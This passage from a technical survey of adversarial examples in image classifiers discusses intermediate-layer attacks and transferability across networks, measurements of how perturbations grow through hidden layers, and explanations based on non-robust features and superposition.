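It then searches within the same pixel budget for a new image x″ whose own change, Δ″ = φₖ(x″) − φₖ(x), has the largest dot product with Δ′. The dot product is larger when the change is longer and when it points more nearly in the direction of Δ′. A change 1.5 times as long as Δ′ but turned 30° away from it scores 1.30 times as high as Δ′, so the attack would select it over Δ′. The budget prevents this trade of direction for length in pixels, but nothing directly limits the length of a change at a hidden layer.

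An earlier version, *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), by Huang, Gu and colleagues, gives results for every target layer. Its attack scores length and direction separately instead of using the dot product. The attack used a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, starting from the result of ten steps of repeated FGSM and adding ten steps of its own. The table shows how accurately four networks classified the altered images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. All four networks were about 95% accurate on unaltered images. A stage is a group of residual blocks.

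| Target layer | ResNet18 (attacked) | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| First normalisation | 12.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| Stage 1 | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Stage 2 | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Stage 3 | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Stage 4 | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| Logits | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
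| Repeated FGSM only, 20 steps | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Attacks targeting stage 3 transferred by far the best to all three other networks, while those targeting stage 4 transferred hardly better than repeated FGSM. Transfer improved unevenly with depth, since targeting stage 1 did worse than targeting the first convolution. On ResNet18 itself, repeated FGSM was still the strongest attack.

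The gains were smaller over a stronger attack, FGSM with momentum, which accumulates gradients over several steps. That attack reduced accuracy to 33.8% on SENet18 and 45.1% on GoogLeNet, and the dot-product version of the Intermediate Level Attack lowered these to 30.6% and 37.7%.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues compared their attack with one that pushes all layers away from their original values. Inception-v4's accuracy was 15.2% on images their attack crafted using Inception-v3, and 36.3% on images from the other attack, which they had to reimplement because its code was not public. Their attack targeted a convolution near the start of Inception-v3, before its Inception modules, so the best layer to target is not necessarily as deep as stage 3 of ResNet18.

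An attacker who can't test the attack on other networks needs another way to choose the layer. Huang and colleagues target each possible layer in turn and measure ‖Δ″‖ / ‖Δ′‖, the factor by which the attack has lengthened the original change, at every layer. The ratio usually peaks at the targeted layer, and they choose the latest layer that produces a peak. For ResNet18, this is stage 3. For GoogLeNet, it is a late layer, although with the momentum attack as the starting point, targeting a much earlier layer transferred slightly better, by at most 1.3 percentage points.

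### What transfer says about shared layers

Huang and colleagues hypothesized in 2018 that different networks learn similar low-level features and begin to diverge at some depth. If so, an attack should transfer best when it targets the last layer whose features are still shared. As further evidence, they attacked 256 channels of one ResNet18 layer separately. The attacks transferred better to GoogLeNet when the channel's activations varied more across the dataset, which they took as a sign that such channels carry information common to both networks.

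Sabour and colleagues' result also suggests that late representations differ between networks, since a close match at FC7 rarely produced the guide's class in other networks. But transfer is only indirect evidence that networks share representations. If similarity between networks were all that mattered, attacks on the earliest layers should have transferred at least as well as attacks on stage 3. An attack must also be able to change its target layer strongly, and the change must persist through all later layers.

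The 2019 explanation relies less on shared features. To estimate the direction that transfers best, Huang and colleagues crafted a perturbation against all four networks together, then compared it with the one from repeated FGSM. In ResNet18, the two perturbations changed the later layers in more similar directions, so repeated FGSM was a better guide to transfer at those layers. Starting from the joint perturbation improved attacks on the early layers most, as this explanation predicts.

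Attacking layers near the output has a different problem. In the attacked network's last layers, the boundary between classes is almost or exactly linear, while the boundary on which many networks agree probably isn't. The attack therefore follows a shape specific to one network. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding three linear layers before ResNet18's output, with and without ReLU after each. Transfer fell less steeply towards the output with ReLU. This supports their explanation, but adding ReLU changes the network as well as the boundary's shape.

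### Early, middle or late

Later work has weakened the case for one best depth. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attacks under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 as the attacked network and a budget of 16/255. The Intermediate Level Attack caused a higher error rate than FGSM with momentum on VGG-16 (68.7% against 57.9%), but a lower one on Inception-v3 (33.4% against 37.4%) and on a vision transformer (12.8% against 14.5%).

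A newer hidden-layer attack, BFA, reached 94.1%, 84.8% and 52.7% on the same three networks. It weights the features within a layer, suppressing those that seem specific to the attacked network and strengthening those likely to transfer. Wang and colleagues conclude that better transfer depends mainly on finding the features that many models use. Their comparison shows that targeting a hidden layer is not enough for strong transfer, though it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from every other difference between the attacks.

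For vision transformers, the best layer for transfer can be much closer to the output. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator network to push an image's features away from their original values in DINO and MAE, two transformers that learned from images without labels. Transfer tended to rise with depth but dropped at the last layer, so they chose the one before it. The layer's complete output was a worse target than its queries or keys, the vectors that self-attention compares to decide how strongly one patch draws on another. An attack that matches a guide needs to match the complete output to fix what later layers do, but this attack has no guide and only tries to disrupt the representation.

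An attacker who has the network itself may only need to change its final representation. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked DINOv2, a pretrained transformer that developers reuse for many tasks. They used PGD to turn its output vectors away from their original direction, without knowing what task the network would be used for. Attacking the patch vectors of the smallest DINOv2 changed each colour value by an average of about 2.5 steps out of 255. This cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the score of a segmentation system built on the same network from 81.4 to 11.6. By comparison, attacking only the segmentation output left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

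The same images transferred poorly and unpredictably to other pretrained networks. They still worked on copies of DINOv2 that developers had adapted by training only small added matrices, and those copies had an accuracy of 10.4%. Copies in which further training had changed all the weights kept an accuracy of 92.4%. Pulfer and colleagues thus found the most reliable transfer between systems that shared most of their weights, which is a much stronger condition than having similar features.

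For networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) reports that attacks transfer best when they target the second convolution of a network called DGCNN. Some recent attacks on vision-language models don't rely on a single layer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) pulls the altered image towards target representations at several transformer layers, because many earlier attacks constrained only the final one. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) uses several image encoders and selects layers by how consistent their gradients are. It calculates these gradients on the unaltered image at the start of each stage of the attack, so the chosen layers can differ between images.

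## Tracing an altered input through the layers

The layers' bounds limit how far a change can grow, and a successful attack shows that the final decision changed. To measure what happened in between, anyone with white-box access can run the original and altered images through the same network and compare their representations at every layer.

### The procedure

1. Choose an image x that the network classifies correctly, and craft an altered version x′ with a stated attack and budget.
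2. Make a control, x + r, where r is random noise with the same L2 norm as the attack's perturbation.
3. Run all three images with the weights fixed and any random operations used only in training switched off. Store the representation φₖ at every layer k. In a residual network, this means the output of each block after the addition.
4. For both x′ and the control, calculate the absolute change, such as ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x)‖₂, and the relative change, which is the same distance divided by ‖φₖ(x)‖₂.
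5. Apply a linear probe, trained beforehand on unaltered images, to each stored representation. Note where its answer for x′ changes to the wrong class.
6. Repeat this for many images, because an average can hide a few with a very different pattern.

In the worked example at (1.0, 0.9), adding (−0.06, +0.06) changes the input by 6.3%, the hidden representation by 18.7% and the logits by 51.4%, relative to each one's length. Adding (+0.06, +0.06) changes them by 6.3%, 6.2% and 5.7%.

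Random noise would be a poor control in such a small network, because a random direction usually has a large component along the one that both layers stretch. The mean squared growth over all directions is (81 + 1)/2 = 41, so noise typically grows 6.4-fold. If an image instead had 3,072 values, and only one direction grew ninefold while the others kept their length, noise would typically grow by about 1.3%, far less than an attack along the stretched direction.

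FGSM moves every input value by exactly ε. Random noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε obeys the same L-infinity limit but has only about 58% of the L2 norm, so part of any difference between their effects would come from the noise's smaller size. Moving every value by ε with a random sign matches both norms.

### Crafted and random changes in residual networks

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, compared FGSM perturbations with uniform random noise of the same magnitude on ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, two residual networks for CIFAR-10. They measured the change after every residual block, correcting for the size of the feature maps.

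Both networks have three stages. In the first two stages, the random and adversarial changes both mostly grew, and the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply over the last few blocks.

To explain the jump, Rothauge and colleagues calculated the Jacobian of each block. Let σᵢ be its singular values and αᵢ the component of the incoming change along the i-th singular direction. For a small change, the length of the outgoing one is

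√(Σ αᵢ² σᵢ²).

Most of the singular values were close to 1, apparently because of the shortcut. When Rothauge and colleagues multiplied the shortcut by a constant, the cluster moved from 1 to that constant. Towards the end of the third stage, fewer singular values exceeded 1 and many more were zero, which would normally make a change shrink. The adversarial change still grew because it was much more closely aligned with the most strongly stretched direction in the final block than in earlier blocks, an alignment that random changes lacked.

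If a block stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the others as they are, a change of length 1 with a component of 0.1 along that direction grows to length 1.4, while one with a component of 0.8 grows to length 8.0. A block's singular values hardly differed from image to image, so how much a change grew depended mainly on its direction.

Rothauge and colleagues say they don't know why the alignment arises, but the way FGSM works offers a partial explanation. FGSM computes its perturbation from the gradient Jᵀ(p − t), where J is the Jacobian of the whole network, and the network then multiplies the perturbation by approximately J. If we ignore that FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, the change in the logits is therefore proportional to JJᵀ(p − t). This is one round of the power method for finding the direction that is stretched most. It explains why the perturbation grows strongly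 overall, but not why it grows so late. Rothauge and colleagues tried only FGSM, showed results for ten images, and caution that other attacks may behave differently.

### Can ReLU amplify an error?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured relative change. Let F(x) be one channel's feature map. Their sensitivity ratio is

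‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖F(x)‖₁, averaged over images,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 under PGD, the ratio for the most sensitive channels rose from one convolution to the next, which Zhang and colleagues call error amplification. Gaussian noise gave a different profile, with a peak at the third layer, a sudden drop and then a steady rise. The noisy images came from a ready-made collection with five levels of severity, so they were not an equal-size control.

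For the last four convolutions, Zhang and colleagues also give the ratio before and after ReLU:

| Convolution | Before ReLU, ε = 1/255 | After ReLU, ε = 1/255 | Before ReLU, ε = 8/255 | After ReLU, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 2.14 | 1.18 | 9.96 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 4.26 | 1.42 | 9.12 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 1.54 | 20.59 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 7.36 | 1.88 | 15.83 |

The ratio jumps at every ReLU and falls again at the next convolution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers cause the amplification and convolutions counteract it. But ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the absolute change in any channel.

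The ratio can still rise because ReLU also shrinks the denominator. For example, a channel might have activations (−2, −1, 0.1, −3) for the original image and (−1.5, −0.5, 0.6, −2.5) for the altered one. Before ReLU, the absolute changes sum to 2.0 and the absolute values of the original activations sum to 6.1, so the ratio is 0.33. After ReLU, the activations are (0, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0). The total change falls to 0.5, but the original sum falls to 0.1, so the ratio rises to 5.

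Averaging makes this worse, because if a channel is almost inactive on a few of the original images, their very large ratios can dominate the mean. This may be why the ratio after the twelfth ReLU fluctuates between 17 and 21 as the budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255, while the ratios before ReLU rise steadily.

Comparing the same position in successive layers avoids the problem. From the tenth to the thirteenth convolution, the ratio before ReLU grew 1.6-fold for a budget of 8/255 and 2.3-fold for 1/255. So relative change accumulates with depth, but much less than the values after ReLU suggest. The change that survives ReLU is large compared with the channel's usual response, which may affect the next layer, but this doesn't mean that ReLU causes the instability.

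Zhang and colleagues also compared targeted attacks with different target classes. The attacks disturbed largely the same channels in the lowest layers but different ones in the highest layers. The researchers then ranked the channels in the last layer of features before VGG-16's output by sensitivity and by contribution to the target class's logit. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43, so the channels that change most are often not the ones that contribute most to the wrong answer.

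### Where the class reading flips

Linear probes can test whether a layer's representation still resembles the correct class, which distances can't show. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, trained a linear probe on each layer's activations, and then attacked the network's final output with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

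The attack changed the final decision but only slightly lowered the accuracy of most probes. Accuracy collapsed in the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only there. The test used 128 attacked images, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. This uncertainty is small compared with the collapse in the last layers, but it makes the slight losses in earlier layers hard to rank.

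Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked individual probes, from the first layer to the last, using 512 images. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but the damage mostly stayed in nearby layers. Attacks on early probes left the middle and late ones mostly intact, and attacks on middle or late probes had similarly local effects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough division into early, middle and late layers, and have used it to build a classifier that combines the layers' predictions by voting.

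The locality does not contradict Sabour and colleagues' attack, in which matching one hidden layer to a guide image usually gave the guide's class. Crossing a probe's boundary is a much weaker condition than a match because it constrains only one weighted sum of the activations. An exact match fixes all of them, and therefore every later probe's output.

Suppose a probe on the hidden layer of the worked example predicts class 1 when the two hidden values sum to less than 2, and class 2 otherwise. For the original input the sum is 1.90, so the probe correctly predicts class 1. The shift (+0.06, +0.06) raises the sum to 2.02, which changes the probe's prediction to class 2 but leaves the network's margin at 0.90. The shift (−0.06, +0.06) leaves the sum at 1.90, so the probe still predicts class 1 while the network predicts class 2. The probe depends on the sum of the hidden values and the network's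 decision depends on their difference, so an attack that changes one prediction can leave the other unchanged.

The attack changes the early layers' representations even when the probe's prediction flips only in a late layer. Running the remaining layers on the altered image's representation from any layer still produces the wrong answer, so the decisive change is already present there. The flip marks the point where the wrong class becomes readable to a linear classifier trained on ordinary images. A second set of probes, trained on attacked images with the network's wrong answers as labels, could test for earlier signs. If such a probe could predict the wrong answers for new attacked images from an early layer, that layer would contain a linearly readable sign of the coming error that the ordinary probe misses.

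### Growth at a few steps

The jump in the residual networks raised the question of whether adversarial changes usually grow in a few large steps. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, examined this on 12 combinations of dataset and network: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each with ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13. If layer k has Dₖ activations, they define the change at that layer and its growth over the next step as

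dₖ = ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x)‖₂² / Dₖ and Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ,

with a small constant added to the denominator of Aₖ. They then measured the growth caused by random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and set a bound for each step at the mean plus three standard deviations. At least one step exceeded its bound in 3.57% of these benign pairs, compared with 87.51% of pairs made with four attacks. On average, the largest step accounted for 70.17% of the sum of all the Aₖ in an attacked pair.

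| Dataset and networks | Attacked pairs beyond a bound | Share of growth in largest step | Most common position of largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNets | 90–98% | 76–90% | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10, VGGs | 96–97% | 63–67% | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 83–84% | 51–60% | third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100, VGGs | 82–84% | 78–80% | fourth to fifth block |
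| ImageNet, ResNets | 85–86% | 71–76% | third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet, VGGs | 82–84% | 53–78% | input to first block |

The rate also depended on the attack. Growth exceeded at least one bound in 99.9% of pairs made with PGD and 93.9% of those made with FGSM. The rate was 79.8% for AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, and 76.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the margin directly. With each of these last two attacks, more than a fifth of the altered images stayed within the benign range at every step.

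The difference between 87.5% and 3.6% is large, but the comparison does not control for the size of the initial change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack with a budget of 8/255 starts from a d₀ of at most 0.001. A horizontal flip that changes pixel values by an average of a quarter of the full range starts from at least 0.06. To produce an equally large change in the logits, the attack's initial change has to grow more than 60 times as much as the flip's. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the attack's much smaller starting change. Of the three benign transformations, only noise resembles the control in the procedure above, and Yun and colleagues pooled it with the other two to set the bounds.

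The 70% figure also depends on defining Aₖ with squared distances, which exaggerates the largest step's share. If one step makes a change four times as long and seven others each make it 1.5 times as long, the largest step accounts for 50% of the sum of the squared factors but only 28% of the sum of the plain factors. Since growth multiplies from layer to layer, one could also add the logarithms of the factors, which gives 33%.

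Dividing by the number of activations affects which step appears largest. The last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 has 512 activations, so if the output layer leaves the length of a change unaltered, the growth Aₖ at that step is 512/10 ≈ 51 for CIFAR-10, 5.1 for CIFAR-100 and 0.51 for ImageNet. As this effect would predict, the largest step in both ResNets was most often the last one on CIFAR-10 but an earlier one on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The benign bounds correct for this effect because the same division applies to benign and attacked pairs, but the position and share of the largest step remain uncorrected. Yun and colleagues' summary lists that share only for attacked pairs, so it is unclear how much ordinary changes are concentrated in one step.

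They call the pattern an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting. For most of the attacks they tried, their results support the claim that growth is unusually strong somewhere in the network. The evidence that this growth is confined to a few layers is weaker.

### What changes with the measure

The choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, followed 1,000 altered images through five convolutional networks. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered images' representations, divided by the number of activations, stayed small through the convolutions and jumped at the final fully connected layer. The cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them, grew through the convolutions, steadily in three networks and unevenly in two. It then nearly vanished in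 the final layer of every network except the ResNet.

Neither pattern reveals the decision. If every activation changes by the same amount c, the Euclidean distance is c√n, and dividing it by n gives c/√n. Moving from a layer with 20,000 activations to one with 200 therefore raises the result tenfold, even though each activation changes by the same amount. The logits (10.2, 10.0) and (10.0, 10.2) give opposite decisions, but the cosine distance between them is only 0.0002, because most of their length comes from a constant shared by both classes, which softmax ignores.

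Many of the altered images also failed to fool the networks, since Yoon and colleagues had crafted them on a separate ResNet-18. The averages therefore may not reflect what happens in successful attacks. The size of a change was, by itself, a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On an Inception-ResNet with 82.0% accuracy on unaltered images, one set with a mean squared change of 1.07 lowered accuracy to 59.4%, while another with a larger change of 1.26 lowered it only to 76.4%.

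Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared heatmaps instead of activations. For each convolution in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, they used gradients to map the image regions that contributed most to the prediction, then measured how similar the original and altered images' maps were. As a control, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the adversarial perturbation. The attack changed the maps more than the noise did, particularly at the first convolutions of the fourth and fifth blocks, which Renkhoff and colleagues consider especially vulnerable.

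They counted a layer as compromised if its map deviated more than the median deviation under noise. By definition, about half of the noisy images also exceed that threshold, so the 80% compromise rate they found at some attack strengths is evidence of an unusual disturbance, but the rate of about 40% at others is not. Some altered images were misclassified without crossing the threshold at any layer. The maps depend on gradients as well as activations, so a layer whose map changes greatly is not necessarily the one whose representation changes most.

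Across these measures, crafted perturbations disturb the hidden layers more than random ones do, and the best evidence comes from comparisons between perturbations of the same size. The later layers of convolutional networks often show the largest differences, but not consistently enough to identify one weak layer. For the VGG networks on ImageNet, Yun and colleagues most often found the largest step at the first block. The probes' predictions flip late, but they measure which class can be read from a layer, so the disturbance could still have been growing from the start.

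### Vision transformers

Transformers are easier to probe in one respect, because every block has the same width. One can apply the network's own output layer to the class token after each block and watch the predicted class develop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) follows predictions across layers in roughly this way. After further training on altered images, the networks tended to reach the correct answer at an earlier layer and with more certainty. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, the alterations were common ones such as blur, and the improvement did not extend to other families of alterations.

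A probe's position within a block also matters. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found that probes work better inside a block than on its output, where researchers usually attach them. When the images differed strongly from those used in pretraining, probes worked best on activations inside the block's small two-layer network. When the difference was slight, they worked best on the normalised output of self-attention. Such differences were also the main reason probes became less accurate in deeper layers, so a poor reading from a late probe is not by itself a sign of an attack. Comparing the altered image with its original at the same position removes this ambiguity.

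*Later Is Better* (2026) measures how strongly the remaining blocks of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, amplify the distortion caused by discarding or merging patch vectors at a given layer to save computation. On images with severe Gaussian noise, the average amplification was 0.92 for distortions introduced in early layers and 0.20 for those in late layers. On clean images, it was also higher for early layers, but by less.

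This does not contradict a late jump in an attacked network, because the two measured quantities are different. If eleven blocks leave a distortion unchanged and the twelfth enlarges it ninefold, a distortion introduced anywhere before the twelfth block grows ninefold by the end, even though all the growth happens in that block. None of these three studies from 2026 traces a gradient attack, so they can't show whether adversarial changes in transformers grow late.

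In a 2025 study, Pulfer and colleagues attacked different layers of the smallest DINOv2 model and found that attacks on the middle layers did the least damage. An attack that turned the final class token away from its original direction, to a cosine similarity of −0.8 with the original token, reduced classification accuracy to 7.5%. Their attack on the patch vectors reduced accuracy to 0.1%, though it turned the class token less, to a similarity of −0.3. The larger rotation reduced accuracy less, so here too, measuring the change in a representation is a poor substitute for checking the model's decision.

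*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) tries to cancel an attack's effects at selected layers. Cancelling them in the first layer alone restored high accuracy. When the treatment began at the last layer and was extended backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until much earlier layers were included, with large gains once it covered layers 3 to 11. The paper concludes that early layers are crucial to stopping the spread of a perturbation. But replacing the complete output of any block, even the last, with its values for the original image would restore the original decision. The treatment must therefore have removed only part of the change in late layers, perhaps because the change had by then spread over more activations than the treatment covered.

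## Explaining why the learned features can be exploited

Hidden-layer measurements show how an attack spreads, but not why a network trained on ordinary images has directions that an attacker can use. Researchers have attributed these directions to patterns in the images, to the way networks pack many features into few dimensions, and to the geometry of high-dimensional space.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

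*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

Their definition of a feature is broad. It covers any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is

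- useful if E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over the data
- robustly useful if E[min y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget
- useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and the worst perturbations remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of the first number gives the correct class 84% of the time, and the sign of the second 98% of the time. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.4 lowers these values to 0.42 and −0.89. The second feature is therefore more useful without an attack, but under attack it usually indicates the wrong class.

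The most accurate linear classifier weights the two numbers by 1 and 20. It is 98.7% accurate on unaltered inputs but only 9% accurate under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.4. A classifier that uses only the first number is 84% accurate on unaltered inputs and 73% accurate under the same attack. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this model, with Gaussian data in any number of dimensions. They prove that, for a given total variance, the most accurate classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions.

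### Learning from images with the wrong labels

If adversarial perturbations contain real features of the target class, a network should be able to learn the classes from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by using PGD to alter every training image until a normally trained network assigned it to a target class, and then relabelling the image with that class. The L2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 of the 255 steps per colour value. To a person, nearly every image in the new training set has the wrong label. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary images with correct labels:

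| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in the list, labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine larger ones, are harder to judge because 118 of those 203 classes are dogs. A network that always answered "dog" could be right 58% of the time if each original class contributed the same number of images.

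The "next class" version is the stricter test, because a network that learned what people see would give the next class for ordinary images too. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the next class only 16.2% of the time and the correct class 43.7% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues crafted the perturbations on a robust network instead, the new network gave the next class 65.5% of the time and the correct class 5.8% of the time.

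This version also avoids a possible objection to the random one. An attack towards a random class may slightly strengthen visible features of that class, and the new network could learn from those. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* and found that it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. With next-class labels, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so learning from them would lower accuracy on ordinary images.

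Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset to test the opposite prediction, that removing non-robust features should remove the weakness. They began with a robust network, trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each training image x, they picked another image at random, changed its pixels until the network's last hidden representation of it nearly matched that of x, and gave the result x's label. Features that the robust network ignores should keep their values from the random image, which carry no information about the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network.

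| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered test images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images matched on the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images matched on the normal network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images therefore made ordinarily trained networks considerably more robust, though far less robust than adversarially trained ones. Networks trained on the two matched datasets had similar accuracy on unaltered images, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain their difference in robustness.

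The hypothesis may also explain transfer, since networks that learn the same non-robust features should fail on the same perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled normally trained networks whose architectures had learned more from these images.

### Perturbations without useful features

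These experiments show that some adversarial perturbations carry useful features, but others may not. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them with the target labels did not learn to classify ordinary images well. He concluded that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one classifier and reflect nothing in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, but argue that useful non-robust features would be enough on their own to keep networks vulnerable.

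*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. A network can have both kinds of weakness, so finding one attack of either kind doesn't show what causes the others.

Under the definitions, a feature can count as useful and non-robust even if the part an attacker changes carries no information about the label. For example, a robust, useful feature can be added to one that is pure noise but easy to change. The sum is still correlated with the label, and an attacker can reverse it by changing only the noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point, which they credit to Goh, but reply that such features can't explain their results. If such features were responsible, the perturbations would contain only noise, and a network that learned to associate that noise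 with the labels would do no better than chance on ordinary images.

Another question is whether the second network merely copies the first, as a student network can copy a teacher from its answers. In their reply to the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues note that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. It could be copying the first one's features, but that would help on ordinary images only if those features were useful. Training on Nakkiran's examples fails even though their labels also match the first network's answers, which suggests that matching those answers isn't enough for the second network to learn to classify ordinary images.

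### The same features under other training objectives

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They used supervised networks to create robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained new networks on them with four objectives. These were ordinary classification, filling in masked patches, removing noise with a diffusion model, and contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations. They measured each representation's accuracy with a linear probe and divided it by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

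The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well for ordinary classification but poorly for the other objectives. In the reverse experiment, features that Li and colleagues extracted from a contrastive network similarly gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive training, but 18.7% with ordinary classification and 10.1% with masked patches, which is hardly better than chance.

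Adversarial examples also transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet and an Inception network all trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. The separation between objectives is only partial. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler attack that pushed the representation away from its original value lowered it to 33.2%.

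Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective, and compare them to backdoors, meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training data to control a network's answers. The comparison goes too far, because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary test images. A network that learned only the pattern would fail on those images, but the networks of Ilyas and colleagues did not. Non-robust features also meet the definition of usefulness, which requires only a correlation with the label. Networks that fill in masked patches probably ignore non-robust features because a change of two or three steps per colour value hardly affects the reconstruction error. Li and colleagues' results do undermine the broader idea that non-robust features are properties of images that any good learner would find.

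They also question how robust the "robust" dataset makes a network. Networks trained on it had 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% found earlier. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was about 12%, but that budget allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.87, so part of the drop comes from the larger perturbation. The robustness nearly vanished with self-supervised training, and Li and colleagues infer that the data alone can't account for all of the vulnerability.

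### How interference adds up

A different explanation starts from superposition. When feature directions overlap, the reading v_j·h contains the feature's own strength a_j plus interference from the other features. If an attack changes each strength aᵢ by δᵢ, it therefore changes the reading of feature j by

δ_j + Σ δᵢ (v_j·vᵢ), where the sum leaves out i = j.

Suppose 50 features each overlap the target by 0.1, and the attack raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to the reading, but together they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, half of what the target would contribute at full strength, even though the attack hasn't changed the target. If the same 50 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically add about 0.07. A bias of −0.3 before a ReLU would suppress random interference of that size but let 0.2 of the attack through.

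The same linear argument applies here, with features in place of pixels. Interference matters most when an attacker can't simply change the target feature, either because the budget limits each change or because a large change would alter what the image shows. Gorton and Lewis (2025) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference can build up with depth, because one layer's false activations become inputs to the next and can interfere there too.

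### Changing superposition in toy models

If interference causes the weakness, networks with more superposition should be easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis tested this in a small network that compresses 100 features x into 20 hidden values and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

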